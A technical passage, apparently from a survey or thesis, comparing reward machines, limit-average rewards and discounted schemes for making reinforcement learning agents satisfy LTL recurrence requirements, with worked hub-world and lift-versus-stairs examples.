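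Oura and colleagues prove that the augmented automaton accepts the same runs as the original. If every subgoal recurs, the record fills up and resets infinitely often, and the agent earns credit for each subgoal once between resets. Conversely, if the agent earns credit for each subgoal infinitely often, it serves each of them infinitely often.

The bits also limit the rewards an agent can collect after it stops serving a subgoal such as B. The record can reset at most once more, and only if B's bit was already 1. After that, B's bit stays at 0, each of the other subgoals can earn credit at most once, and then the rewards stop. By contrast, an agent rewarded for every visit can keep collecting rewards from A forever. With the record, a positional policy on the product either earns credit for all subgoals infinitely often or eventually stops earning rewards. Oura and colleagues use this fact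 to prove that discounting can work when γ is close enough to 1.

The record needs more memory than the counter. With k subgoals, the record has 2ᵏ − 1 possible values, since it resets as soon as all bits are 1, while the counter has only k. For two subgoals that is three values against two, but for ten it is 1,023 against 10, and for twenty more than a million against 20. However, the record gives rewards sooner. In the example of the three subgoals in reverse order, it gives a reward for each of the six visits, whereas a counter that gives rewards only on wrap-arounds gives just one.

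In the corridor experiment, Oura and colleagues compared the record with a plain Büchi automaton in 100 training sessions of 1,000 episodes each. Both methods eventually found a policy that satisfied the formula, but the record got there faster. However, the plain automaton both fixed an order and gave a reward only once per round, so the comparison changes two things at once. A designer can keep the small counter and reward every advance, since advances happen infinitely often exactly when wrap-arounds do. In the reverse-order example, this gives three rewards in six visits. With only two subgoals, as in the experiment, an agent that alternates between them would earn a reward on every visit with either the record or this counter. It is therefore unclear how much of the record's advantage came from its larger memory.

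### Reward machines

A reward machine outputs rewards where a Büchi automaton has accepting transitions. Toro Icarte, Klassen and colleagues (2020), in *Reward Machines*, define it by the following parts:

- a finite set of states, with a starting state and possibly some terminal states, which end the task;
- an update rule, which gives the next machine state for the current one and the labels that are true after the agent's latest move;
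- a reward rule, which assigns to each machine state a Markov reward function that applies while the machine is in that state.

In one example of a reward machine, a robot has to bring coffee to an office. The robot earns nothing in the first machine state. When it picks up the coffee, the machine moves to the second state, where the robot earns a reward for reaching the office. For a task that never ends, the designer leaves out the terminal states.

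For the hub world, we need two states. The table gives the reward and the next machine state for each move.

| Machine state | Agent enters A | Agent enters B | Agent returns to H |
|---|---|---|---|
| A is due | 1, then B is due | 0, no change | 0, no change |
| B is due | 0, no change | 1, then A is due | 0, no change |

This machine produces the switch reward. It is also the counter automaton for two subgoals with a payment on every advance.

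Alternation is optimal for every γ. Let V be the best return the agent can expect from the hub, which is the same whichever room is due because the rooms are interchangeable. Going to the room that is due earns 1 immediately and returns the agent to the hub two steps later, so V = 1 + γ²V, which gives V = 1/(1 − γ²). Going to the other room earns nothing on this trip and at best γ²V afterwards, which equals V − 1. Repeating a room therefore lowers the return from that point by exactly 1, whatever the value of γ.

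The timing of the rewards matters more when there are many subgoals. With a hub, 20 rooms and γ = 0.9, a wasted trip again lowers the discounted return by 1 if the counter machine gives a reward of 1 on every advance. If it gives that reward only on wrap-arounds, a wasted trip at the start of a round lowers the return by about 0.0035. An optimal agent still avoids the waste, but a learner that estimates values from noisy experience will find the difference hard to detect.

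All of this assumes that the agent sees the machine state. Toro Icarte and colleagues point out that the rewards are then Markov rewards on the product, so any ordinary learning algorithm can run there. Their method also uses the machine's rules, which are known because the designer wrote them. After every move, it works out the reward and next machine state that the move would have produced from each of the other machine states, and the agent learns from all of these experiences. In the hub world, an agent that enters A when B is due earns nothing, but it learns that the same move would have earned 1 if A had been due.

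One of their experiments is close to the hub-world task. A simulated cheetah-like robot with six joints has to run from point A to point B and back as often as possible in 1,000 steps, and earns a reward of 1,000 for each lap. With the additional experiences, the robot completed about nine laps by the end of training. With a method that trains a separate policy for each leg, it completed about six, because each policy ran at full speed to its own point and overshot it. An ordinary learner on the product was still no better than random after 30 million steps, even though it had the same memory and reward as the method that used the additional experiences. A suitable reward machine therefore does not guarantee that the agent will find the rewarded behaviour.

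### Why this is consistent with the impossibility results

The hub-world machine gives a bounded, discounted reward, and every optimal agent meets the requirement. This does not contradict the theorems about such rewards, which concern either all runs or all worlds. The machine's return does not separate all the runs that meet the requirement from those that do not, and we built the machine for a single world.

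It does work in many others, though. Suppose that wherever the agent is, it can still reach each subgoal with positive probability. Then for every γ, every policy that maximises the rewards of a counter machine that pays 1 on each advance meets the recurrence requirement with probability 1. The proof has four steps:

1. From every state of the product, the agent can reach the subgoal that is due, so the best return it can expect from there is positive. The product is finite, so all these returns are at least some number c > 0.
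2. At any point in a run, an optimal policy must still have an expected return of at least c. Otherwise the agent could improve the policy by changing what it does from that point on.
3. Choose T so large that the rewards more than T steps ahead are worth at most c/2. The next T steps must then contribute at least c/2. They cannot contribute more than 1/(1 − γ), so the probability of a payment within T steps is at least c(1 − γ)/2.
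4. The probability that n such stretches in a row pass without a payment is at most (1 − c(1 − γ)/2)ⁿ, which approaches 0 as n grows. With probability 1, the payments therefore never stop, and the agent serves every subgoal infinitely often.

This reward can therefore fail only in a world that contains a trap, a state from which some subgoal cannot be reached. The dead end in the counterexample by Alur and colleagues and the broken lift are both traps.

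The counter adds no traps, because the requirement on the rest of the run is the same whichever subgoal is due. Kazemi and colleagues prove more generally that all reachable states of a deterministic automaton accept the same sequences exactly when adding or removing a finite beginning never affects acceptance. For other requirements, the automaton can introduce traps into a world that has none. Their example is "from some point on always *a*, or from some point on never *a*". Once the automaton has committed to one case, it cannot reach the accepting state for the other. Kazemi and colleagues therefore build a reward machine with an extra move that returns the automaton to its starting state with a penalty, and they combine it with average rewards.

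### Whether reward machines can express infinite tasks

Published descriptions of what reward machines can express seem to contradict each other. Shao writes that they are less expressive than LTL because they cannot express specifications over an infinite sequence, and that they are equivalent to regular expressions, which describe sets of finite sequences. *Omega-Regular Reward Machines* (2023) also presents its formalism as extending reward machines from finite to infinite horizons. But the main theorem of *Reinforcement Learning with LTL and ω-Regular Objectives* is that every requirement a Rabin automaton can recognise, including every LTL requirement, can be translated into a reward machine with limit-average rewards. Shao's thesis mentions this result in its literature review.

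The comparison with regular expressions is correct for a single reward. As Toro Icarte and colleagues explain, the reward at each step can depend on the history only through which of a finite set of regular expressions the history matches. A reward machine cannot, for example, give a reward that depends on exactly how many times the agent has visited A when that number has no limit. But a run has infinitely many rewards, and whether the machine expresses an infinite task depends on how they are combined. The table compares three ways of combining the hub-world machine's rewards.

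| How the payments are combined | Separates the runs that meet the requirement from the rest | Every optimal policy meets it with probability 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Is there a payment infinitely often? | yes | yes |
| Discounted sum | no | yes |
| Limit average | no | yes |

In the first row, the reward machine is a Büchi automaton whose accepting transitions are the ones that give reward. The limit average does not separate runs that meet the requirement from runs that don't, because it can be 0 even if the agent visits both rooms infinitely often.

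The machine's input also matters. The negative result of Alur and colleagues about □◇*b* applies only to limit-average reward machines that read labels alone. The machines in *Reinforcement Learning with LTL and ω-Regular Objectives* read the full transition, including the states and the action, so they can record which transitions have occurred. The paper notes that its theorem is therefore compatible with the negative result.

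Shao's statement is therefore true of a reward machine as a device that classifies finite histories. It is misleading if it suggests that a designer cannot use a reward machine for a task that never ends, since the two-state machine for the hub world is used for such a task.

Some recent work makes the machines more powerful. Kazemi and colleagues use machines that can change state at random, let the agent choose between several next states, or change state without reading any input. *Pushdown Reward Machines for Reinforcement Learning* (2025) goes beyond finite automata to machines with unbounded memory. A recurrence requirement with a fixed number k of subgoals does not need unbounded memory, because k machine states are enough to record which subgoal is due.

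## Long-run average reward as a replacement for discounting

A long-run average ignores any finite part of a run, so it solves a problem that no single discount factor could for the robot that chooses between the lift and the stairs. If each round earns a reward of 1, a robot that always takes the lift completes finitely many rounds and then sits in the broken lift forever. Its limit-average reward is 0, whether the lift breaks down once in a hundred trips or once in a million. A robot that always takes the stairs completes one round every 20 steps, for an average of 0.05. Any risk of a breakdown lowers this average, because the robot averages 0 in the runs where it gets stuck. Every optimal robot therefore avoids a lift that can break down, and the designer does not need to know how likely a breakdown is.

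Long-run average reward can also express "never enter the cellar". Alur and colleagues express such safety requirements in all worlds with a machine that gives a reward of 1 per step until the first violation and 0 from then on. An agent that stays out of the cellar for a thousand steps and then walks in has a long-run average reward of 0, whereas its discounted sum with γ = 0.99 is almost the maximum.

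Using long-run average reward instead of discounting does not remove the need for memory, since every limit-average Markov reward in the hub world has an optimal policy that neglects a room. Even with memory, the outcome depends on what the designer chooses to reward.

### A fast gamble against a slow certainty

Suppose an agent has to choose once, at the start, between two routes:

- The gamble leads with probability 0.9 to a loop in which the agent serves all the subgoals every 2 steps. Otherwise the agent gets stuck and never serves any of them.
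- The sure route leads to a loop in which the agent serves all the subgoals every 20 steps.

With a reward of 1 per round, the gamble has an expected average reward of 0.9 × 1/2 = 0.45, and the sure route has 1/20 = 0.05. An optimal agent takes the gamble and meets the requirement with probability 0.9, although the sure route would meet it with probability 1. It would even take a gamble that failed 89% of the time, since 0.11 × 1/2 = 0.055 is still more than 0.05.

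The lift did not cause this problem because the robot took the risk on every trip, so a breakdown was certain eventually. Here the agent takes the risk only once, and if it succeeds, it works ten times as fast forever. Working faster increases the average reward when each round is rewarded, even though the requirement doesn't depend on speed.

A designer could try to remove the advantage of speed with a timer. The machine counts the steps since the last completed round and gives a reward of 1 on each step while the count is below 20. Both loops then average 1, so the gamble's expected average is 0.9 and the agent prefers the sure route. But if the sure loop took 40 steps, it would average only 0.5, less than the gamble. A higher limit helps in deterministic worlds, where the number of states bounds how long a round has to take, but random worlds have no such bound. If the agent on the sure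 route completes a round with probability 0.01 at each step, the 20-step timer gives a reward on only about 18% of steps. For any other limit, a small enough probability has the same effect.

### Why labels alone are not enough

Theorem 3 of Alur and colleagues generalises this failure to machines that read only the labels, a restriction that lets the designer write one machine for a formula and use it in every world. No such machine works for "b infinitely often" with limit-average rewards. For any such machine with rewards between 0 and 1, the proof constructs a world where it fails.

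1. If the machine reads b at every step, it eventually goes round a cycle of its own states. Call this a positive cycle, and call a cycle on which it reads no label at all a negative one. In a world where one action leads to b at every step and the other leads to no b ever, the first must earn more. A suitable opening sequence of labels can steer the machine into any of its cycles, so every positive cycle must have a higher average than every negative cycle. There are finitely many cycles, so the gap is at least some ε > 0.
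2. The machine's graph has a part that the machine cannot leave and in which it can get from every state to every other. This part contains a negative cycle. From a state on that cycle, the machine can read b once and later return to the same state. A world can therefore take the machine round the negative cycle m times, show it b, bring it back, and repeat this forever. The label b recurs, but if m is large, the average is less than ε/2 above that of the negative cycle.
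3. Now let the agent choose between this sparse loop, which it reaches for certain, and a positive cycle, which it reaches with probability p and otherwise ends up in a dead end. If p is close enough to 1, the risky choice has the higher average, but it meets the requirement only with probability p.

The theorem covers several subgoals too. We can use the same worlds and make all k subgoals true wherever b was true.

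Alur and colleagues left open whether a designer who knows a particular world's states, actions and labels, but not its probabilities, could build a suitable machine for it.

### Paying for where the agent is

*Reinforcement Learning with LTL and ω-Regular Objectives* gives an affirmative answer by rewarding the agent for where it is rather than for what it has just achieved. The reward relies on the end components of the product. An end component specifies a set of states and the actions the agent may use in each, none of which can lead out of the component. Under any policy, with probability 1, the states and actions that occur infinitely often in a run form an end component, and the run meets the requirement exactly when that component is accepting. If the agent earned 1 for every step in a suitable component, a 2-step loop and a 20-step loop would both average 1.

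We assume for now that the designer knows which transitions are possible, but not how probable they are. An agent can earn the maximum from the obvious reward, 1 for every step in any accepting end component, without meeting the requirement. For example, in a world with two states, the agent may be required to visit the second infinitely often. In the first state it can stay or move to the second, and from the second it can only go back. The two states together form an accepting end component, so the agent earns 1 per step even if it stays in the first state forever. In the hub world, the whole product with the counter is an accepting end component, so an agent that always goes to A also earns the maximum.

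An accepting component can thus contain a smaller one that is not accepting. Using only *simple* components, which allow exactly one action in each state, solves this problem. An agent that stays in a simple accepting component therefore visits every state in it infinitely often with probability 1, including those required for acceptance.

Rewarding only simple components does not exclude any way of meeting the requirement, because every accepting component contains a simple accepting one. To find one, take a state s with at least two allowed actions. Choose a path from s to an accepting state that does not return to s, keep the first action on this path, and delete another action at s. Then remove all states that the agent can no longer reach from s. The accepting state is still there, and every remaining state can still reach s, so the result is a smaller accepting component. Repeating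 this eventually leaves one action per state.

The designer can now build the machine, which follows the automaton's state and pays as follows:

1. List simple accepting components until the list includes every product state that belongs to any of them. Call these states *covered*.
2. For each covered state, prescribe the action of the first component on the list that contains it.
3. Pay 1 for every step that starts in a covered state, and 0 for every other step.
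4. If the agent takes a different action from the prescribed one in a covered state, pay nothing after that step, ever again.

The order of the list matters because components can overlap. An agent that follows the prescriptions may move from one component to another, but only to one earlier on the list, so it eventually settles in one.

Every run now has an average of either 1 or 0. It is 1 if the agent reaches a covered state and follows the prescriptions from then on. Two inequalities show that the reward has the right optimal policies:

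- *No policy's average exceeds its satisfaction probability.* A run with average 1 settles in a simple accepting component, so with probability 1 it meets the requirement.
- *For every policy, some other policy has an average at least as high as the first one's satisfaction probability.* The second policy imitates the first until it reaches a covered state and then follows the prescriptions. Runs of the first policy that meet the requirement reach a covered state with probability 1.

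The maximum average reward therefore equals the maximum satisfaction probability, and any policy that maximizes average reward also maximizes satisfaction probability. The inequalities also imply that a policy whose average reward is within ε of the maximum has a satisfaction probability within ε of the maximum.

In the gamble example, the agent now earns 1 per step in either loop. The gamble is worth 0.9 and the sure route 1, so the agent takes the sure route. It would do so even if the gamble succeeded 999,999 times in a million.

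### When the possible transitions are unknown

A designer who knows which transitions are possible has a considerable advantage. The loop through the lift is an end component if the lift cannot break down, but not if it can, because then one of the loop's actions can lead out of it. Alur and colleagues' counterexample for discounting and the detour counterexample for limit-average Markov rewards both depend on the designer not knowing whether some probability is exactly 1.

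Without this knowledge, the machine has to work out the components while the agent acts. Its state consists of the automaton's state, a record of the product transitions so far, and a flag. The machine treats the recorded transitions as the only possible ones and gives reward for the simple accepting components they form. The flag is initially up, and it goes down if the agent departs from a prescription by making a transition already on record. While the flag is down, the machine gives no reward. Any new transition raises the flag again, but since there are only finitely many transitions, the agent can depart from the prescriptions and recover only finitely many times.

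Suppose a robot uses the lift on every trip. Once it has gone all the way round, the record contains a closed loop through both rooms, and the machine gives a reward of 1 per step. If the lift later breaks down, the transition into the broken state is added to the record, and the loop no longer counts as an end component. The rewards stop, and the average over the whole run is 0. If the lift cannot break down, the rewards continue forever and the average is 1. With discounting, the rewards from before a breakdown would still count toward the total.

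The general proof works the same way. Suppose the agent stays forever in a set of states and actions that the record wrongly lists as an end component. It then takes the component's actions infinitely often, so with probability 1 every possible outcome of those actions eventually occurs, including the one that leads out. Therefore, with probability 1, a run with average 1 settles in a real accepting component, which gives the first inequality. For the second, the imitating policy switches to the prescriptions when it reaches a simple accepting component of the real world. This policy depends on transitions that the designer does not know, but the proof only requires that the policy exists.

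This proves Theorem 12: in the all-worlds sense, limit-average reward machines can express every requirement that a Rabin automaton recognises.

Theorem 12 is compatible with Theorem 3 because its designer learns the world's states and actions before building the machine. That machine reads transitions as well as labels, so it recognises a loop by its states, however rarely b is true there. The proof of Theorem 3 instead starts with a fixed machine and then constructs a world with a loop on which b is true too rarely for that machine.

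The drawback is that the machine can be large. If the designer knows which transitions are possible, it needs only the states of the automaton and one more for "no further rewards". *Reinforcement Learning with LTL and ω-Regular Objectives* conjectures that this is about as small as such a machine can be. Otherwise, the number of machine states grows exponentially, because every set of transitions is a possible record. For example, a world with three states and two actions, combined with a two-state counter, has 36 conceivable product transitions, which allow about 69 billion records. The record can change at most 36 times in a single run, so the agent encounters few of the possible records, but what it has learned under one may not hold under the next.

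It is also unclear whether a designer can always find such a list of components in polynomial time. A variant of the construction avoids this problem. Standard graph algorithms quickly find the largest accepting components, and the designer picks one simple component inside each. The agent may have to travel to a chosen component without earning reward, but this does not affect its long-run average reward.

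### The component reward in the hub world

The product of the hub world and the counter contains three simple components. In one, the agent always goes to the room that is due, and in the other two, it keeps going to the room that is not due. The counter wraps around only in the first, so only the first is accepting. The accepting component covers all four product states, and in it the agent must alternate between the two rooms. (The original construction marks accepting states instead of accepting transitions, but the argument is the same.)

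The table compares the limit averages under the counter machine that gives a reward of 1 per advance with those under the two component machines. The coin-flip figures hold with probability 1.

| Policy | Satisfaction probability | Counter machine | Components, transitions known | Components, transitions recorded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alternate, starting with A | 1 | 0.5 | 1 | 1 |
| Alternate, starting with B | 1 | 0.5 | 0 | 1 |
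| Flip a fair coin on every trip | 1 | 0.25 | 0 | 0 |
| Alternate for ten trips, then go only to B | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

When the transitions are known, A is due first, so an agent that starts with B departs from the prescription and earns nothing from then on. The recording machine is less strict because it prescribes nothing until it has recorded a good loop. Both give the coin-flip policy an average reward of 0, although it meets the requirement with probability 1. The all-worlds sense allows this, but it makes the component reward useless for ranking policies that are not optimal. In the hub world, the plain counter machine ranks these four policies better.

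The component reward also introduces a trap into a world that had none. With known transitions, the agent loses all later rewards after one wrong turn. With recorded transitions, the agent can no longer recover once it has made all six transitions of the product, so the next repeated room ends its rewards. A learner that explores will soon repeat a room, and it then receives no more rewards to learn from unless someone resets it to the start.

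### Learning without resets

Many agents cannot restart after a mistake. In 2022, Kazemi and colleagues proposed a method for an agent that learns in a single uninterrupted run, and they extended it in a journal version published in March 2026. They assume that the world is *communicating*, meaning that from every state, the agent can reach every other state with positive probability under some policy. The hub world is communicating, but the worlds with the gamble and the unreliable lift are not, because the agent cannot get back from the dead end or the broken lift.

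In a communicating world, the highest satisfaction probability for the requirements Kazemi and colleagues consider is either 0 or 1. If the agent can reach an accepting component of the product, it can keep trying until it succeeds. It never has to choose between a fast but risky route and a slow but certain one, so the designer can safely return to rewarding progress.

The method covers absolute liveness properties, which stay true of a run when any finite beginning is added to it. The recurrence requirement is one such property. Kazemi and colleagues prove that the intersection of two absolute liveness properties is also one, unless it is empty. This gives a second way to show that the recurrence requirement qualifies. Each □◇*g*ᵢ is an absolute liveness property, and an agent that serves the subgoals in rotation satisfies all of them, so their conjunction is nonempty and therefore also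 an absolute liveness property.

A recurrence requirement also remains true if a finite beginning is removed. Kazemi and colleagues call properties with both features *fairness* properties, and for these the journal version makes a weaker assumption about the world. There must still be a part in which the agent can get from anywhere to anywhere, but there may also be states that it cannot keep returning to under any policy, such as an entrance with no way back to it.

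Their reward machine follows the automaton for the requirement and pays

- 1 for each accepting transition,
- a penalty c < 0 for each *reset*, the extra move that returns the automaton to its starting state,
- 0 for everything else.

The resets affect only the automaton, so a robot can make them while it keeps working. They ensure that the product is communicating whenever the world is. From any product state, the agent can return to the world's starting state and reset the automaton, and from there it can reach everything it could reach at the start.

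The penalty must be large enough that the agent gains nothing by resetting forever. Let p be the lowest long-run frequency of resets among the positional policies on the product that never stop resetting. If c is below −1/p, all these policies have a negative average, whereas an agent that never resets cannot average less than 0. An optimal positional policy therefore resets only finitely often. If its average is positive, then wherever it ends up, it makes accepting transitions forever. The automaton accepts what follows the last reset, and because the requirement is an absolute liveness property, it still holds when the earlier steps are included. If the best possible average is 0, no policy can meet the requirement, so all policies are equally good.

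The value of p depends on the transition probabilities, so the designer has to guess c, much like guessing a sufficiently large γ in the discounted schemes. For a recurrence requirement with the counter automaton, however, any negative c is enough. The agent can achieve a positive average by serving the subgoals in rotation, so an optimal agent keeps making wrap-arounds. Even if it also kept resetting, the counter would have to go from 1 to k before each wrap-around, which requires serving every subgoal.

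The restriction to positional policies on the product matters for some other requirements. Kazemi and colleagues give the example of "from some point on, always a". An agent could stay in a for one step, leave and reset, then return for two steps, then three, and so on. The resets become so rare that its average reward is as high as if it had stayed in a forever, but it leaves a infinitely often and so violates the requirement. The counter avoids this problem because the recurrence requirement is met whenever the counter wraps around infinitely often.

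### What the experiments found

Kazemi and colleagues tested their method with *Differential Q-learning*, an algorithm for average rewards. It keeps an estimate of the average reward per step and a table of values for the available moves. After each move, it changes that move's value in proportion to

reward − estimated average + best value in the new state − old value of the move

and it adjusts the estimated average in the same direction. Its proof of convergence requires a communicating MDP, which is why the resets matter.

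Kazemi and colleagues tested their method on ten communicating worlds with 4 to 2,592 states, and the products had up to 15,426 states. They compared it with two discounted methods. The first, by Hahn and colleagues (2019), turns the requirement into reaching a target state. The second, by Bozkurt and colleagues (2020), uses a discount factor that depends on the state.

In the first experiment, no method could restart the agent at its initial state. Kazemi and colleagues drew 200 random combinations of settings for each method and world, and trained for 10 million steps with each. In many of the worlds, every policy the discounted methods learned had satisfaction probability 0. The new method reached probability 1 in all ten worlds with some, but not all, of its settings.

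In the second experiment, the discounted methods restarted regularly, while the new method still ran without restarts. All the settings were tuned by hand, and the learned policies were checked to be optimal. The new method's training time, averaged over five runs, was the shortest of the three in three worlds and the longest in three others. In a small frozen-lake world it took 0.99 seconds, against 20.23 for the method of Hahn and colleagues and 9.88 for that of Bozkurt and colleagues. In the world called "doublegrid" it took 16.43 seconds, against 3.45 for Hahn's method and 3.09 for Bozkurt's.

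These results are good evidence that the method can learn without restarts, but weaker evidence for averaging itself. The new method differs from the other two in how it adds up rewards and in having an extra reset move, and the first experiment does not separate the effects of these two changes. Also, if every subgoal always remains within reach, as in a communicating world, a discounted counter machine already makes every optimal agent meet the recurrence requirement, whatever γ is, so any advantage of averaging there has to come from how well agents learn.

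### Adding a second aim

Averaging also lets a designer rank a requirement above an ordinary reward. Kazemi and colleagues look for the policy with the highest average reward among those that maximise the satisfaction probability. Such a policy may need unlimited memory. Suppose the agent in the hub world must visit both rooms infinitely often and also earns 1 for each visit to A. If it goes to B after every k trips to A, its average reward is k/(2k + 2), which is 0.45 for k = 9 and 0.495 for k = 99. No fixed k achieves the upper limit of 0.5, but an agent that keeps increasing k does, and it still visits B infinitely often.

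Kazemi and colleagues get close to the limit with finite memory by adding one bit to the machine. Normally the agent collects the ordinary reward. At each step, with a small probability β, the machine switches to a second mode in which every step earns less than the worst ordinary reward. It switches back when the agent makes an accepting transition. For small enough β and large enough penalties for resets, the optimal positional policies on this product maximise the satisfaction probability, and their average reward is as close to the best possible as the designer wants.

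The learned policies met the requirement with probability 1 in all seven test worlds. In one world, the highest possible average reward was 1, and the agent reached 0.999. In the other six, the highest possible average was 0. The measured average was within 0.004 of that in five of them and −0.1 in the sixth.

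## Discounted approximations and what a learner can be promised

The average-reward algorithm of Kazemi and colleagues is guaranteed to converge only if the agent can get from every state to every other. Q-learning with discounted rewards doesn't need this assumption, and converges in every finite MDP as long as the agent keeps trying every action in every state. This is one reason many designers still discount.

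No bounded discounted reward works in every world. Each discounted scheme therefore has at least one parameter that must be close enough to its limit, and how close depends on probabilities the designer does not know. The schemes below all run on the product of the world with a suitable automaton, such as the counter.

### Ending the run at random

In 2019, Hahn and colleagues reduced a Büchi condition to the simpler task of reaching a target. Whenever the agent makes an accepting transition, the run ends with probability 1 − ζ and otherwise continues. The agent's only aim is to make the run end in this way. A run that would otherwise make infinitely many accepting transitions ends with probability 1, because the chance that it continues past n of them is ζⁿ.

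Hahn, Perez and colleagues (2020), in *Reward Shaping for Reinforcement Learning with Omega-Regular Objectives*, restate the theorem behind this scheme. It has two main parts:

- For every ζ strictly between 0 and 1, a policy ends the run with probability 1 exactly when it meets the requirement with probability 1.
- For every world there is a ζ₀ below 1 such that, for all ζ from ζ₀ up to 1, every policy that maximises the probability of ending the run also maximises the satisfaction probability.

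Take the robot that chooses between a lift and the stairs, and suppose the lift breaks down with probability p on each round trip. If the robot always takes the lift, the run ends with probability

(1 − p)(1 − ζ) / (1 − (1 − p)ζ)

which is 0.909 for p = 0.001 and ζ = 0.99. If it always takes the stairs, the run ends with probability 1. The stairs therefore win for every positive p and every ζ, as the first part of the theorem guarantees.

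The value of ζ matters when no policy is certain to succeed. Suppose the stairs are behind a door that jams with probability 0.1, leaving the robot outside forever. The stairs now score 0.9, so the robot chooses the lift unless ζ is above 1 − 9p/(1 − p), even though the lift is certain to fail eventually. This threshold is about 0.991 for p = 0.001 and 0.999991 for p = 0.000001, so a designer who does not know p cannot tell whether ζ is large enough.

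A ζ close to 1 also delays the reward, because the agent receives none until the run ends. Hahn and colleagues fix this by giving an undiscounted reward of 1 for every accepting transition up to that point. Each of these transitions ends the run with probability 1 − ζ, so the expected total is the probability of ending the run divided by 1 − ζ. The new reward therefore ranks all policies in the same order as the old one. The designer can also leave out the random exit and give a reward of 1 for the first accepting transition, ζ for the second, ζ² for the third and so on. Discounting then happens only when the agent receives a reward, so waiting does not reduce the total.

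The stairs beat the lift at every ζ because waiting is not discounted, but this can also mislead a learner. Bozkurt, Wang and colleagues (2019) point out in *Control Synthesis from Linear Temporal Logic Specifications using Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* that Q-learning without discounting may settle on wrong values. In the broken lift, for example, the robot's only move leads back to the same state and earns nothing, so each update replaces the state's estimated value with itself. If the learner starts with an estimate of 1 everywhere, its estimate for the broken lift stays at 1. With a discount factor slightly below 1, every update lowers the estimate a little, and it tends to 0.

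### Two discount factors

Bozkurt and colleagues therefore discount at every step, by a factor of γ_B after an accepting state and γ after any other state. The agent receives a reward of 1 − γ_B in each accepting state and 0 elsewhere. The return is largest when every state is accepting, in which case it equals (1 − γ_B)(1 + γ_B + γ_B² + …) = 1, so a policy's score always lies between 0 and 1.

They prove that, as γ approaches 1, the score of every positional policy on the product approaches that policy's satisfaction probability. Every world therefore has a threshold γ′ such that, for all γ above it, the optimal policies maximise the satisfaction probability.

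The two factors limit two different errors. The first concerns policies that meet the requirement and lose part of their score while they wait. If an accepting state recurs after n other steps on average, the score from that state is at least

1 / (1 + n(1 − γ)/(1 − γ_B))

so 1 − γ has to be small compared with 1 − γ_B. The second error concerns policies that fail after some initial success. An agent that passes through m accepting states before it gets stuck can score up to 1 − γ_B^m, so γ_B has to be close to 1 as well. Bozkurt and colleagues state only the first condition in the theorem, as (1 − γ)/(1 − γ_B) → 0, but their proof also lets γ_B approach 1. The theorem needs both. If γ_B stayed at 0.99, the first condition would hold, yet the score of a lift with p = 0.001 would approach 0.91 instead of 0.

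Suppose again that the stairs take 20 steps per round and the lift takes 2, with one accepting state in each round. Counted from an accepting state, the scores are

stairs: (1 − γ_B) / (1 − γ_B·γ¹⁹)

lift: (1 − γ_B) / (1 − γ_B·γ·(1 − p))

The table gives them for p = 0.001. The satisfaction probabilities are 1 for the stairs and 0 for the lift.

| γ_B | γ | Stairs | Lift |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 0.9999 | 0.842 | 0.902 |
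| 0.99 | 0.999999 | 0.998 | 0.910 |
| 0.9999 | 0.9999 | 0.050 | 0.083 |
| 0.9999 | 0.999999 | 0.840 | 0.091 |

With the values in the first row, an optimal robot takes the lift and is certain to fail. Raising γ enough corrects the choice, but raising only γ_B does not, because the stairs have the higher value exactly when γ¹⁸ > 1 − p. For p = 0.001, γ must be above 0.99994. The threshold is the same with a single discount factor and a reward of 1 per round, so the second factor brings no benefit in this comparison.

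It does help when the agent takes a risk only once. If the lift can fail only on its first trip, with probability 0.01, a robot that earns 1 per round takes it at every γ. With γ_B = 0.99 and γ = 0.999999, any loop that goes on forever scores nearly 1, whether it is fast or slow. The lift then scores 0.990 and the stairs 0.998, so the robot takes the stairs. But the robot still takes the lift if the risk is small enough. With a failure probability of 0.001, the lift scores 0.9989 and the stairs 0.9981.

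Bozkurt and colleagues say their algorithm is guaranteed to find a policy that maximises the satisfaction probability in an arbitrary unknown MDP. The guarantee holds for a large enough γ. According to their proof, γ is large enough once every policy's score is within d/2 of its satisfaction probability, where d is the smallest positive difference between the satisfaction probabilities of two policies. The designer can't calculate such a γ because both d and the waiting times depend on the unknown transition probabilities.

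### One discount factor and a weaker promise

Oura and colleagues keep a record of served subgoals, give a fixed reward each time a new one is added, and use a single discount factor γ. They prove that if some positional policy on the product satisfies the formula, there is a γ* below 1 such that maximising the discounted return with any γ above γ* produces a policy that satisfies it.

The proof compares how returns grow as γ approaches 1. A policy that fails in every run earns rewards only until it gets stuck, so its expected return stays below a fixed number. If a policy has a positive probability of earning rewards forever, its expected return grows without limit and exceeds the failing policy's once γ is close enough to 1. The value of γ* depends on how long failing policies can keep earning rewards, and on how soon and how often the successful policy earns them.

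However, in this theorem a policy "satisfies" a formula if its probability of satisfying it is greater than 0, so the fast gamble that fails 89% of the time counts. With γ close enough to 1, an agent that earns a fixed reward per subgoal prefers that gamble to the slow route that always works, which the theorem allows. Oura and colleagues leave maximising the satisfaction probability to future work.

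### Rewards that grow with success

A learner can also be drawn towards accepting states that are easy to find but lead to a dead end. Shao and Kwiatkowska (2023) address this in *Sample Efficient Model-free Reinforcement Learning from LTL Specifications with Optimality Guarantees* by rewarding early visits to accepting states less than later ones. They add a counter to the product that records how many accepting states the agent has visited, up to a maximum K. When the counter is at n, the next accepting state gives a reward of Rₙ, which is at most U, and multiplies later rewards by 1 − Rₙ. All other steps multiply them by γ. With K = 0, this is the two-factor scheme with γ_B = 1 − U.

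They prove that every world has a U and a γ for which the optimal policies maximise the satisfaction probability. Shao, whose thesis presents the same method, criticises earlier guarantees for leaving it unclear how to choose such parameters in practice. The 2023 paper suggests

U = 1/C and γ = 1 − 1/(C·N + F)

where C is the expected number of accepting states that the agent visits before a failing run gets stuck, N is the expected number of steps between accepting states in a successful run, and F is the expected number of other states before the agent is safely in its final loop. The paper's appendix adds that this choice is generally sufficient if the best policy's satisfaction probability is about 0.5 higher than that of the next best.

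The lift and the jamming door show that it is not always sufficient. With p = 0.001, C is about 1,000 and N is 20, so the formulas give U = 0.001 and γ = 0.99995. With K = 0, the lift scores 0.488. The stairs score 0.513, but the robot reaches them only with probability 0.9, so going through the door scores 0.462. The robot therefore takes the lift, although the lift has a satisfaction probability of 0 and the door has one of 0.9. This happens because, with U = 1/C, a failing policy can collect up to 1 − (1 − 1/C)^C, or about 0.63, before it gets stuck. A smaller U and a larger γ would correct the choice.

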